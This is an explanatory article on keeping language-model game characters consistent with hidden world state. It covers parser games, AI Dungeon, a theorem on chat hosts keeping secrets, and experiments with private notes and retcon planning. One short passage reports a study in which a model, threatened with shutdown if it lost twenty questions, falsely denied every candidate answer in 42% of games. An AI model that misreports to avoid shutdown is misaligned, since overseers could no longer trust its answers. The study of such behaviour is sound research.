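# Keeping language model characters consistent with hidden world state in interactive fiction and games

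## What does it mean for a game character to be consistent with a hidden world?

A non-player character (NPC) is a game character that no player controls, such as a shopkeeper, a guard or a murder suspect. For most of the history of games, a writer composed every line an NPC could speak. Some games now generate those lines with a language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The player can type anything, and the character answers in fluent sentences that no writer prepared.

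A game's world state is everything that is true in the game at a given moment, whether or not the player knows it. It can include which suspect committed the murder, which door is locked, and what the cook knows that the gardener doesn't. The hidden state is the part that the game has not yet shown the player, and in a mystery it is most of the game. Canon is whatever the player has already seen, done or heard, and no one can change it without the player noticing. Nothing in a language model ties its sentences to any of this, so it can write "the door swings open" just as fluently when the door is locked.

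The problem is easiest to see in interactive fiction, where the whole game happens in text. Eric Eve's *What is Interactive Fiction?* defines the form narrowly, as a turn-based program that takes typed input, responds mostly in text, and has both a parser, which interprets the player's commands, and a world model, which simulates the story's places and objects. In newer games, a language model may do both jobs and act as the narrator, describing the world and deciding what happens, as a human game master does in a tabletop game.

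### How a language model produces a reply

A language model produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Software first converts the text into numbers that stand for tokens. The model estimates how likely each possible token is to come next, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and the model runs again on the longer text. A hundred-word reply takes somewhat more than a hundred rounds.

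A model's context is the text it reads before it starts a reply, and the game assembles a new one on every turn. *How are AI responses generated?*, a help page for AI Dungeon, the first widely played game of this kind, describes the steps. The player's app sends the latest message to a server, which adds stored notes about the world and the last part of the story, then sends the whole block to the model. The model continues the text. Play does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so the model carries nothing over to the next turn, and a character appears to remember the player's name only because the game has sent it again.

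A fact can therefore get into a reply only from the context or from the general patterns the model learned in training. The model can learn from training that greenhouses have glass walls, but not who died in the greenhouse of a game written last week.

### The murder of Mr Hale

Mr Hale, who owned a country house, died in his greenhouse at nine in the evening. The player is a detective who may question three members of the household. Iris, the steward, killed Hale. Tom, the cook, was in the cellar at the time, stealing wine, and wants nobody to find out. Ruth, the gardener, saw a figure in a green coat near the greenhouse. The coat was Iris's, but Ruth believes it was Tom's.

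| Character | At nine o'clock | What the character knows or believes | What the character should do when the detective asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, the steward | Killing Mr Hale in the greenhouse | Knows that she did it | Lie: she was in her office with the accounts |
| Tom, the cook | Stealing wine in the cellar | Has no idea who did it | Withhold: he was "downstairs", and no word about wine |
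| Ruth, the gardener | Outside, within sight of the greenhouse | Believes that the green coat was Tom's | Say what she believes, which is false |

All three should leave the detective with a wrong or incomplete picture, and the model that plays them must do this without adding falsehoods of its own. A false statement that neither the author nor the character's role called for is a hallucination, so whether a sentence counts as one depends on who says it. Ruth should say "That was Tom's coat." Iris knows better, so she would be lying if she said it, which could be appropriate if the author wants her to frame the cook. If Tom said the coat was his, that would be a hallucination, because he would be inventing evidence against himself for no reason. Checking whether statements are true is therefore not enough to judge these characters, who must meet at least four separate demands.

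The most familiar kind of consistency is agreement with the world state. Suppose the detective asks Tom how he heard about Mr Hale's death, and Tom answers, "Ruth came running in to say he was lying dead in the library." Mr Hale died elsewhere, and everyone in the house knows it. Tom has no reason to lie, and the author never planned the error. It would be a small slip in ordinary conversation, but the player of a mystery is looking for such slips and will reasonably conclude that Tom is lying about the scene of the crime, then search the library.

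A character also has a knowledge boundary, the line between what it knows and what it doesn't. Ruth crosses hers when she says, "It can't have been Tom. He was down in the cellar helping himself to the wine." Her statement is true and would pass a check against the world state. But Ruth was outdoors and has no way of knowing that Tom was in the cellar, and her statement contradicts the mistaken belief that the plot depends on her holding.

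Withholding concerns things that a character does know. Suppose the detective asks Tom where he was at nine, and he says, "In the cellar, taking two bottles of the good claret. Please don't tell anyone." The answer is true, Tom knows it, and it sounds like him, but it is a leak, a reply that gives away hidden state before the game intends. Tom could avoid the leak without lying by saying, "Downstairs, same as every evening." But if the detective finds the gap in the wine rack and confronts him with it, the author may well want him to confess, so somebody has to specify what unlocks the confession.

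Iris has the hardest part because she has to keep the same cover story, the false account that a lying character maintains, all evening. Early on she tells the detective that she was in her office with the accounts from eight until ten. Twenty questions later he asks again and she replies, "As I said, I was upstairs counting the linen." She hasn't admitted or leaked anything, but she has contradicted her cover story. An author might want Iris to slip at a chosen moment to reward a clever question, but this slip is accidental, and the player can't tell it from a deliberate clue. Every detail she improvises about the office, such as the lamp being low or the ink having run out, becomes canon as soon as the detective hears it, so a liar has to keep track of both what happened and what she has said happened.

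Each of these failures has to be checked against a different record. Catching Tom's mistake about the library requires the world state, and catching Ruth's remark about the cellar requires a list of what she knows. Tom's confession breaks a rule about timing, and Iris's linen room conflicts only with her own earlier words. A model can easily do well on one demand and badly on another. If it answers every question truthfully, it agrees perfectly with the world state but ruins Tom and Iris as characters. If it always answers "I couldn't say, sir", it never leaks anything, but players would soon quit.

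### Games that keep the facts in code

Before language models, interactive fiction stored the facts of its world separately from the prose. In the usual world model, as Eve describes it, space consists of separate rooms, and everything in the game is in a room or inside something else that is. A letter might be in a drawer, the drawer in a desk, and the desk in a study. *The world model described*, part of the manual for Inform, a leading authoring language, specifies that each object belongs to exactly one kind at any moment, such as a room, an item or the player. According to Nick Montfort, a scholar of interactive fiction, the program produces its text from the underlying simulation.

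Suppose a player types GO NORTH and a closed door is in the way. The parser identifies the action, and a good one will try to open the door first without making the player ask. The program looks up the door, finds it locked, and prints a refusal. Rephrasing the command doesn't change the result, because the lock is a value in memory that only certain actions alter.

Infocom, the leading publisher of such games in the 1980s, built the murder mystery *Deadline* (1982) this way. A rich businessman lies dead in his locked library, and the player has twelve hours of game time, at a minute per turn, to investigate. Jimmy Maher's *Playing Deadline, Part 1* (2012) introduces the five suspects, most of whom have secrets and possible motives. The player questions them with commands of the form ASK someone ABOUT something. The housekeeper, for instance, stayed up reading a novel until four in a room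 beside a squeaky staircase, and she can vouch that nobody used the stairs after about eleven. Her testimony can't change however often the player asks about it, because a writer composed it and the program can only print it.

Code can contradict itself too. MobyGames' *Deadline* records a bug in which one suspect, Ms. Dunbar, killed herself while a second Ms. Dunbar kept walking around the house, heard the shot and ran in to see what had happened. A player who then tried to examine her had to specify whether they meant Ms. Dunbar or the body of Ms. Dunbar. But an error like that is in a specific place in the program, and a programmer who finds it can fix it for every player at once.

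Coded games can also represent what characters suspect. One example in the Inform 7 documentation stores which detective suspects whom and which evidence clears whom, so a character's reaction depends on what the player is carrying. Research games such as *Talk of the Town* went further and stored each character's own beliefs, including mistaken ones.

For conversation, most games settled on a simpler method, the dialogue tree. It offers a menu of things to say, each with an answer that a writer composed and each leading to a further menu. The author meets all four demands while writing the tree. Ruth cannot mention the cellar, because nobody wrote her a line about it, and Iris's alibi stays the same because it is the same piece of text. The resulting conversations are stiff, as they were with the ASK and TELL commands, which usually tied each topic to a single stock answer. The essay *2000*,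 from the series 50 Years of Text Games, quotes a session of *Deadline* in which the player asks Ms. Dunbar about the murder and she stammers in fright. When the player tells her about the murder, she yawns. When the player asks again, she repeats the stammer word for word.

The essay's main subject is *Galatea* (2000), in which Emily Short developed the authored character about as far as anyone had. The game has one room and one NPC, a statue who has come to life, and the player is an art critic who talks to her. Short wrote hundreds of replies, and the program records which dialogue Galatea has already spoken. It also arranges topics in a connected tree and measures the distance between the old topic and the new one, so she can remark on an abrupt change of subject. A hidden sympathy score determines how far she turns to face the critic, and her mood affects which subjects she will discuss.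 If the critic asks about her sculptor after telling her that he is dead, she answers quite differently than she would have before.

Although Short wrote every line, she did not control every conversation. In *Multilinear IF*, she put the number of endings at 30 or 40 and admitted to having lost track; the essay counts at least seventy. Many hundreds of routes lead to those endings, and she expected that some jarring combinations had survived her testing. There is also no single hidden truth about Galatea. Depending on the conversation, she may turn out to be a robot, a real person or something supernatural, and each playthrough only has to make sense by itself. Galatea can't answer a question that Short didn't foresee.

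### AI Dungeon, where the story is the only record

Nick Walton set out to remove that limit. Walton was a student at Brigham Young University who had recently started playing Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers, and he liked that players could attempt anything and a human dungeon master would decide what happened. At a hackathon in the spring of 2019, he tried to get the same from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. The first version of *AI Dungeon* offered the player a menu of actions written by the model, and they were close to gibberish. One option in a surviving transcript begins "You attack me with a slice of bread".

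In November OpenAI released the full GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, up from 117 million in the version Walton had started with. Walton trained it further on about 30 megabytes of text from a website of choose-your-own-adventure stories and replaced the menu with an empty text field. In his release post, *AI Dungeon 2 is Released!* (2019), he promised that players could take any action they could express in language. The game had 100,000 players within a week and more than a million by February 2020, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*.

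The parser and the world model were gone. The program kept no list of characters, places or possessions. In the essay's phrase, "words went in, and new words came out". On each turn, the game sent GPT-2 the opening description and the previous ten prompts, according to *Here Be Dragons*, a news item about a short film that two players made from their session. Apart from the opening description, the model could not read anything from before those ten prompts.

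Players discovered the consequences immediately, and many enjoyed them. In one transcript under Walton's post, the opening text gives a peasant character only a pitchfork. Another commenter reported that their first act as a fantasy peasant was to shoot at the soldiers with a .45. In a parser game that command fails because the program finds no gun among the peasant's possessions. In *AI Dungeon*, mentioning the gun was enough to make it exist. A wizard who tried to fly fell straight down, then tried again and succeeded within the same reply. The film-makers' squire asked some bandits for their sword, and they handed it over.

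Walton founded a company, Latitude, to develop the game, and much of its work since then has gone into choosing what text the model receives. Early on, players gained a way to pin facts that the game would send with every request. Latitude's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?* describes the current scheme, which divides the context by a budget. Instructions, pinned plot facts, a story summary and the player's latest action may take up to 70% of the context. Of whatever remains, roughly half goes to recent story, a quarter to retrieved memories and a quarter to "story cards", notes that the game includes only when one of their trigger words has come up in the last few actions. If the first group uses its full share of a 4,000-token context, about 600 tokens (a few hundred words) are left for recent story and 300 for the cards. Suppose a card with the trigger "coat" says "the green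 coat belongs to Iris". If a detective asks what everyone was wearing that evening and nobody has mentioned a coat recently, the game leaves the card out and the model answers without it. A longer context leaves more room, but Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon* points out that it also makes every reply more expensive. Even when a fact reaches the model, it is only more text for the model to continue. The scheme has no check to block a reply that contradicts the card, whereas a parser game can keep a locked door from opening. Later commercial games have added more software around the model.

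Better models helped *AI Dungeon* respect canon, which was in the context for the model to read, but they didn't supply hidden state. In 2020 Latitude gave paying players access to GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. A player interviewed for Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) repeated an old experiment with a character who has wings and a beak, and the game was now much better at remembering that she got about by flying. In another session with the new model, the player knocks at a locked door and a library guard answers from behind it, offering a chance to try for a certain book in return for a win at chess. In a parser game, that guard would have been an object in the room before anybody knocked. In *AI Dungeon*, neither the guard nor the chessboard existed until the model wrote them, so a player who had picked the lock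 instead might have walked into an empty room.

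## Can a language model hold a secret that is written down nowhere?

In *AI Dungeon*, the guard behind the locked door didn't exist until the model described him, and this caused the player no problem. But in hangman, the host must think of a word at the start, draw a blank for each letter, and check every guess against that same word. Most chatbots, if asked to host, will say they have thought of a word and print the blanks. In an ordinary chat, only that message carries over to the next turn. If the player then guesses A, the model has to answer from the visible conversation, which doesn't contain the word.

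A mystery can have the same problem. Suppose the designer of the Hale mystery wants a different murderer in every game, and instructs the model to secretly pick one of the three suspects before the detective arrives. The model replies that it has picked one. If the game then sends back only the visible conversation, no murderer exists when the detective asks the first question, and nothing determines whether Iris should be lying.

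In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026) describe playing the game in November 2025 on three commercial chat apps, running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three said they had chosen a word and answered whether it contained an A. The researchers then asked whether the word was written anywhere. GPT-5.1 answered that it was not, and that its earlier claim "was role-play, not an actual stored state". That admission is weak evidence, because the researchers had begged the model to be completely honest and admit that it had no word. Gemini's case is stronger, because the app displays a summary of the model's private reasoning. The summary gave the secret word as GALAXY on the first turn and JUNGLE on the second, when Gemini told the player that there was no A.

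Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, had already described this behavior using twenty questions. They argued that a chatbot hosting the game doesn't pick an object and stick to it, as a person would, but makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones. The set of objects that still fit, which they called a superposition, shrinks as the game goes on. They proposed testing this by having the model reveal its object and then regenerating the reply. Sometimes the second reveal will be a different object that also fits all the answers, which could not happen if the model had settled on an object at the start. In a footnote they added that the chatbot could easily be made to commit to an object by recording it in a monologue hidden from the player or writing it into the visible chat in coded form.

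### The impossibility theorem

Baldelli and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. A public-only chat agent, in their definition, is one whose reply depends on nothing except the visible conversation so far and the player's new message:

reply ~ π( · | visible history, new message)

The symbol π stands for a probability distribution over replies, so the agent may behave randomly, but it has no hidden notes. In a private state interactive task, the host privately chooses a secret from a set, and a fixed rule determines the correct reply to every message, given the secret and the history. In Hangman, the set is a dictionary, and the rule determines where the guessed letter goes, if anywhere.

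The host must be consistent and preserve secrecy. It is consistent if all its replies follow the rule for a single secret. It preserves secrecy if at least one other candidate still fits the visible record, until the game's own rules have narrowed the candidates to one. By the theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee both when there are two or more possible secrets.

A dictionary of two words, "coat" and "boat", is enough to follow the proof.

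1. The player proposes a game and the host prints four blanks. Both words fit, so the secret is safe.
2. The player guesses C. If the secret is "coat", the rule requires the host to put a C in the first blank. If it is "boat", the rule requires a miss.
3. The host's reply can depend only on the opening, the blanks and the guess, and these are the same in both cases. The host therefore shows a C with the same probability, *p*, whichever word is the secret.
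4. Consistency requires *p* = 1 if the secret is "coat" and *p* = 0 if it is "boat". No value of *p* does both.

Randomness doesn't help, because a host that tosses a coin gives the right reply half the time in either case. The host could avoid this problem by printing the word at the start, but then the player would have nothing to guess.

### A secret that could not have been otherwise

The last step of the proof compares two games that have the same visible record but different secrets, and it may be that only one of those games can happen. Suppose a model's weights make it play "coat" every time it sees this opening. It always shows the C, and there is no game in which it should have reported a miss. This model is a public-only agent because its replies depend only on visible text. It is consistent because all its replies fit one word. The model also preserves secrecy, since "boat" still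 fits the record until the player guesses a C or a B. It therefore meets every definition that Baldelli and colleagues give, so the theorem is false as they state it.

The proof needs one more assumption, which is that the same visible record could have gone with either secret. That holds if the host picks at random at the start of each game, or if somebody else picks and doesn't tell the host. With this assumption the argument works, and it even yields a number. A reply that cannot depend on the secret will match it with a probability of at most

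max over *r* of P( the correct reply is *r* | visible history )

The host can do no better than give the reply most likely to be correct. If "coat" and "boat" are equally likely, that reply has a one-half chance of being correct. If the model always plays "coat", the chance is one, so the obstacle disappears.

Researchers have deliberately trained models to hold such secrets. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes the "Taboo" models, each of which learned one keyword in training. The prompt tells the model to think of a word and hint at it, but doesn't supply the word. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined 21 such versions of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, with secrets such as "gold" and "book". Its method looks for the secret in the numbers that the network computes internally, at points in the text where the word never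 appears. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one of the patterns it picked out had the secret word among its top four matches. These secrets are inside the network, but each model's secret is the same in every game, so a player who has finished one game of Hangman already knows the answer to the next. A fixed secret could work for a mystery in which Iris is always the murderer, although a line in a hidden prompt would do the same without retraining.

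In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a number from one to ten. Then, in separate conversations, they asked whether the number was one, two, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model has chosen a number, the rates at which it answers "yes" must add up to 1, because "yes" is the right answer to exactly one of the ten questions. For 11 of the models the total was below 0.05, meaning they answered "no" to nearly every question.

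A total near 1 is harder to interpret. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, which looks like success, but it scored 2.18 when the range was one to three and 0 when the range was one to thirty. At a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens, GPT-4o answered yes to seven in 89.5% of trials and yes to almost nothing else, for a total of 0.985. It had a strong habit of agreeing to seven without having stored the number anywhere, which is very hard to distinguish from keeping a secret by looking only at its answers.

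There is another way around the theorem, which needs no fixed secret at all. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, describe a host that draws a fresh secret on every turn from those that fit all its earlier answers, replies as that secret requires, and forgets it again. When the player guesses C in the two-word game, this host in effect tosses a coin. Over many games it shows a C half the time, exactly as an honest host would after picking "coat" or "boat" at random, and it never contradicts itself. The player cannot tell the two apart from how games turn out. (Whether a mystery needs more than this is a question of design as much as engineering.)

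The theorem therefore rules out a fairly narrow case, in which a host makes a fresh choice for each game, keeps no record of it, and still answers according to that choice. A host can still default to one word, work out a word from the wording of the opening, or improvise. It can also keep notes that the player doesn't see, but then it is no longer a public-only agent and the theorem doesn't apply.

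### How well models improvise

Improvising without contradictions is hard because every reply has to agree with all the earlier ones. Kocakir and Ugurdag measured how hard this is in bulls and cows, a game related to Mastermind. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host reports how many digits are correct and in the right place, and how many are correct but in the wrong place. There are 27,216 possible numbers. A sensible player typically has about 54 of them left after three guesses and five after four, so by mid-game the earlier replies have ruled out most of the answers the host could give.

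In simulations, a host that ignored the history had contradicted itself by the fourth guess in 52% of games and by the seventh in every game. Even a host that respected the history on 95% of turns contradicted itself in 12% of games.

ChatGPT Voice did much worse than that. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against it on November 26, 2026, with a program choosing the guesses. It claimed to have a number in every game, but between the fourth and seventh guess its answers reached a point where no number could fit them all. In one game its first six answers left a single candidate, 73685. The program guessed it, and ChatGPT reported two correct digits. When the program asked for the number at the end of each game, ChatGPT gave one in four of the five games, and each conflicted with at least four of its own answers. In the fifth it said it had forgotten. Five games on one account, all in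 Turkish, can't give a precise failure rate, but the result is far from marginal. The simulated host that best matched these games gave answers consistent with the history on only about 30% of turns.

Older results partly support this. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o silently pick an object and then answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. The model finished without contradicting itself in 13.5% of 200 trials, and lasted about 75 questions on average. They attribute the contradictions to the model not having an object in mind. But when they told GPT-4o its object with every question, it still finished without contradiction only 21% of the time, and only 27.5% when they also supplied the correct rankings of weight, length and so on. Most of the failures must have had some other cause. Writing the secret down spares the model from having to fit each answer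 to all the earlier ones, but the model can still answer questions about it incorrectly.

Another of their experiments, adapted from a mind-reading trick, shows how a model that reasons well can succeed without choosing anything beforehand. The model is told to think of four numbers, then duplicate them, shuffle them, set one aside and discard others. If it follows every step correctly, the last number left equals the one it set aside. Most models that answered directly succeeded in under 6% of 150 trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it replies, succeeded every time. But because the trick works for any four numbers, R1 could have chosen them when the final question arrived and then worked through all the steps, so its perfect score doesn't show that it had chosen any numbers earlier.

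### What changes when the model can keep notes

A single conversation can't reveal whether a host has a secret, since a good improviser would look the same as a host that has one. Baldelli and colleagues therefore copied conversations partway through and continued each copy separately, much as Shanahan and colleagues had suggested doing with the regenerate button. A scripted player started a game of Hangman and played for four turns before the conversation was copied. In one copy, the player asked the host to reveal the word. In five others, it asked whether the secret was a particular word, using a different word in each. All five words fit the board, and one was the word revealed in the first copy. To pass, the host had to say yes to that word and no to the other four.

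In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden disease, and the player asked about symptoms. The researchers ran 50 games for every combination of task, model and method, using two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, which are open reasoning models from OpenAI and Alibaba. In the plain condition, the researchers deleted the model's reasoning after each turn, as many chat interfaces did at the time. In another condition, they kept all of it.

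They proposed giving the model a private working memory, a short block of notes that it reads on every turn and the player never sees. In the version that worked best, the software calls the model twice per turn. In the first call, the model writes the public reply. In the second, it reads that reply, along with any reasoning behind it, and rewrites the notes from scratch. In one Hangman game, the notes listed the secret word ("puzzle"), the lives remaining and the letters guessed. The percentages below are the shares of games in which the host passed.

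| Model | Hangman: nothing kept | Hangman: reasoning kept | Hangman: private notes | Diagnosis: nothing kept | Diagnosis: reasoning kept | Diagnosis: private notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% | 2% | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% | 26% | 54% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% | 14% | 82% | 56% |

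In Hangman, plain models passed 2 to 12% of the time, models that kept their reasoning 82 to 98%, and models with private notes 76 to 100%. The notes typically stayed under 100 tokens, while the retained reasoning took up about ten times as much of the context and grew with every turn.

Baldelli and colleagues found that Qwen3 32B passed 92% of its Hangman games when the software forced it to update its notes every turn, but at most 12% when the model decided when to update them. GPT-OSS 20B also did worse when it had to patch individual lines of its notes instead of rewriting the whole block, dropping from 76% to 30%.

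The failures took four forms, which are easy to picture in a Hale mystery where the model picks the murderer.

- Leakage: the model names the murderer before anyone has asked it to.
- Over-confirmation: it reveals Iris and confirms her when asked, but in another copy of the same conversation it confirms Tom as well.
- State substitution: it reveals Iris, then denies that it was Iris and confirms Tom.
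- All denial: it reveals Iris, then denies every suspect, including her.

No single failure dominated. GPT-OSS 20B mostly denied everything, especially in the diagnosis task. GPT-OSS 120B also mostly denied everything in that task, but in Hangman it often confirmed several words.

Baldelli and colleagues also tested Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS, four existing memory systems that let chatbots recall earlier conversations. In Hangman, the systems scored between 0 and 14%, no better than having no memory. They did poorly because their memories lacked the secret word, which never appeared in the conversation. Mem0, for example, summarized the conversation faithfully, storing entries such as the player's wish to guess the letter H.

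In the diagnosis task with GPT-OSS 120B, Mem0 reached 50%, almost level with retained reasoning at 54%, which looks like a counterexample. Baldelli and colleagues don't explain this result. The Mem0 entries they publish contain only material from the visible conversation, so the disease is unlikely to have come from there. A more plausible source is the model's strong preference for sarcoidosis when asked for a realistic but non-obvious disease, as the instructions did. If it picks sarcoidosis independently in every copy of the conversation, it passes the test with nothing stored, like the model that always plays "coat". That would also fit its 26% in the plain condition. But this preference can't fully explain the result, because MemoryOS scored only 2% with the same model, and with 50 games per cell, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Perhaps the notes retrieved by Mem0 made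 the model more likely to choose sarcoidosis, while those retrieved by MemoryOS made it less likely.

Qwen3 32B is an exception in the opposite direction. In the diagnosis task, it scored 16% with its reasoning kept and 18% with private notes, barely above the plain condition, and it usually failed by naming the disease outright. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that its training to be helpful and transparent overrode the rules of the game, though they didn't test this. The same model with the same kind of notes passed 92% of its Hangman games, so it can withhold a secret in some settings. The diagnosis task also invites the host to add a running summary after each answer, which may have given the model more chances to reveal the disease. Either way, notes solve the problem of forgetting, but they don't stop a model from revealing the secret.

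The timing of the fork made little difference. When Baldelli and colleagues reran Hangman on GPT-OSS 120B and forked after two, four, six or eight turns, private notes scored 96 to 98%, retained reasoning 94 to 100% and the plain model 8 to 18%. Retained reasoning had scored only 82% in the main experiment at four turns, which shows how noisy results from 50 games can be. Eight turns is also short, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could keep a secret through hours of questioning.

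Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, ran a similar test using the game of twenty questions, but their models had to write out the chosen object with every answer. Under neutral rules, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B never denied all the candidates. The test counted only that failure, so it would have missed a model that confirmed two objects. When the prompt threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen3 denied every candidate in 42% of games, even though it had to write out its object each time.

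### Whether current products keep the reasoning

The plain condition in these experiments assumes that a model's reasoning is discarded after each turn, which is now often untrue for developers. According to Anthropic's documentation, its API keeps earlier reasoning by default on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, on Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, and on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The API returns the reasoning to the developer's program in encrypted blocks, and the program sends them back with the next message. Anthropic warns that the model won't see any block the program drops. OpenAI's API also returns encrypted reasoning, and on models that support it, the "all_turns" setting gives the model the available reasoning from earlier turns.

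Consumer apps are harder to assess. Kocakir and Ugurdag found no documentation of whether ChatGPT Voice keeps its reasoning between turns. Its five contradictory games suggest that it doesn't, or that the model never writes a number in that reasoning. The account's long-term memory was on throughout and didn't help.

The designer who wants a different murderer every time could therefore let a current model choose, as long as the game sends the model's reasoning back to it and that reasoning includes the murderer's name. But the game's own code can't read an encrypted reasoning block, so it can't look up the murderer. The choice probably won't be very random, either. In the Hangman experiments, GPT-OSS 120B kept choosing "planet", GPT-OSS 20B "python" and Qwen3 32B "elephant", and a model choosing among three suspects may well pick one more often than the others.

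Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a server, rather than the model, choose the number. The server draws it at random, stores it where the model can't read it until the game ends, and scores each guess in code. The scheme also protects the player from a host that cheats without contradicting itself. In their simulation, a host that always gave whichever answer left the most numbers possible made games 41% longer. To guard against this, the server publishes a fingerprint before the first guess, computed from the number and a random string by a function that is practically impossible to reverse. At the end, the player's app recomputes the fingerprint from the revealed number and the stored string, and a mismatch would show that the number had changed.

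## Must the hidden truth be fixed before play begins?

A server can pick a murderer at random as easily as a five-digit number, so the Hale mystery could have a culprit before the detective arrives, or the game could put off the choice. The player can't tell a host with a secret from one that improvises without contradicting itself, and a game that hasn't settled on Iris as the culprit can still change the story if the detective goes somewhere unexpected. Designers disagree about whether to delay the choice.

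Ian Bicking, a programmer who built a text adventure called Intra around a language model, argued in July 2025 for ground truth, meaning "facts that are determined outside of narrative demands". A narrative demand is a setup that calls for a particular conclusion. If a player types "I gloat after disarming my opponent", the sentence only makes sense if the opponent has already been disarmed, and a model continuing the story will tend to write as if this had happened. Bicking compares this to a game of "Trope Chess", in which the player wins by forcing the model into the desired move. He therefore had Intra's code, rather than the model, record which doors are locked.

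*PAYADOR* (2025), a paper on tying such games to structured data, describes a similar case in which a model acting as game master accepted a bazooka as a usable weapon after the player insisted. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but *AI Dungeon* players armed their peasant characters the same way.

Bicking also objects to a world whose contents don't exist until someone looks at them, like the guard behind the library door in *AI Dungeon*. He thinks players notice that something is ungrounded even when they can't say why.

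Gwern's essay *Better Fiction via Retcon Planning* starts from the opposite failure, in which a plot planned in advance doesn't fit what the player does. Most games of this kind invent a world, plan a plot from it, and reveal both as the player explores. Suppose the detective ignores the greenhouse and spends the evening in the village, asking about Hale's will. The game can contradict its plan, let the story drift, or push him back to the greenhouse, which players resent. Gwern would instead keep everything the player has seen and replace the world behind it. This is a retcon (short for "retroactive continuity"), a change to hidden facts, made after play begins, that fits the canon.

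### How retcon planning works

Gwern's procedure has six steps. In the Hale mystery, they might go like this:

1. Canon: the game records only what the player has seen, said, done, inferred or been told. The detective knows that Hale is dead, that he changed his will on Monday, and that the village solicitor seems nervous.
2. Hypotheses: everything else is provisional, including motives, secrets and geography. For now, Iris killed Hale over some missing money, and the solicitor doesn't matter.
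3. Resampling: at a checkpoint, the model writes several new explanations of the story so far and continues each into a possible future plot. In one, Iris forged the will with the solicitor's help. In another, Ruth is Hale's unacknowledged daughter.
4. Selection: the game scores the candidates on qualities such as coherence, believable characters, the player's freedom to act, and how much of the earlier material pays off. It marks down plots that need absurd coincidences. The forged will wins, because it gives the evening in the village a point.
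5. Compression: the game writes the winning world onto a short card, which lists its history, what each character knows, the unresolved tensions, and what no later reply may contradict.
6. Forgetting: the game throws away the detailed future plot and continues from the card and the canon.

Although it looks wasteful, discarding a plot that has just won a contest makes sense, because a plot written to explain everything so far will explain too much, making every dropped cup an omen. The card is too short to hold all those explanations. The larger drawback is computation, since in the extreme case the game would invent a world and write a whole story on every turn. Gwern replies that models have become much cheaper, and that the problem with machine-written fiction is that none of it is worth reading.

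The procedure doesn't solve Bicking's steering problem and may make it worse. What the player says is part of the canon, and candidates score well when they give meaning to the player's actions. If a detective keeps asking about a secret passage, the next version of the house is therefore more likely to have one.

### When changing the culprit becomes unfair

Gwern worries about a "rubber reality" in which nothing stays fixed. The proposed safeguard is a commitment budget, which makes a hidden fact harder to change as its visible consequences accumulate. Hidden facts that the game has not yet used remain easy to change. Gwern would let a game revise facts to give the drama more meaning, but not to change what the evidence proves, and says that a mystery can't keep changing its culprit after the player has inspected the clues.

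The essay gives no formula for the cost. A rule that allows any change consistent with what the player has seen is too weak, as the Hale murder shows. Suppose the game has told the detective that one of the three suspects acted alone, and he finds these clues in order.

| Clue | Who could still be guilty |
|---|---|
| Hale died in the greenhouse at nine | Iris, Tom or Ruth |
| Ruth says she saw a figure in a green coat there, and that the coat was Tom's | Iris, Tom or Ruth, who may be lying |
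| A tailor's label shows that the coat is Iris's | Iris, Tom or Ruth, since anyone could have borrowed it |
| A wine dealer admits that Tom was passing him stolen bottles through the cellar hatch at nine | Iris or Ruth |
| A neighbor was talking to Ruth over the garden wall at nine, and also saw the figure in the coat | Iris |

Under that rule, the game could still switch to Tom after the third clue and to Ruth after the fourth. But the label is good evidence against Iris, though not proof. Suppose that everything the detective has seen by then is eight times as likely if Iris is guilty as it would be if either Tom or Ruth were. If all three were equally likely to be guilty at the start, the probability is now 80% for Iris and 10% for each of the others.

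If the game chose the murderer before it produced any clues, a detective who accuses Iris at this point is right in eight games out of ten. If the game now redraws the murderer at random from the three suspects, he is right in one game out of three, so finding the label didn't help him. If it moves the guilt to somebody he doesn't suspect to create a twist, he is always wrong. Switching therefore becomes unfair at the third clue, two clues before the evidence leaves only one suspect.

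There is a way to redraw the culprit without cheating the detective, which is to choose each suspect with the probability that the evidence supports:

chance of choosing a suspect = P( that suspect is guilty | everything the detective has seen )

The game would then pick Iris 80% of the time, so an accusation against her would again be right 80% of the time. As long as later clues follow from the new choice in the same way, no player could tell this game from one with a fixed murderer. But somebody has to supply the probabilities, and Gwern's selection step instead rewards novelty and payoff, which can favor a culprit whom the evidence doesn't.

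Gwern's definition of canon includes what the player has inferred. Taken literally, this would protect the detective as soon as he concluded from the label that Iris was guilty. But the game receives only what he types, so it would have to infer what he thinks. *Open-World Narrative Generation to Answer Players’ Questions* (Siler, 2022) proposes a system that would model the player's beliefs, infer which questions the player is implicitly asking, and answer them consistently with what the player already knows. It would allow contrived details only where the player is likely to overlook them.

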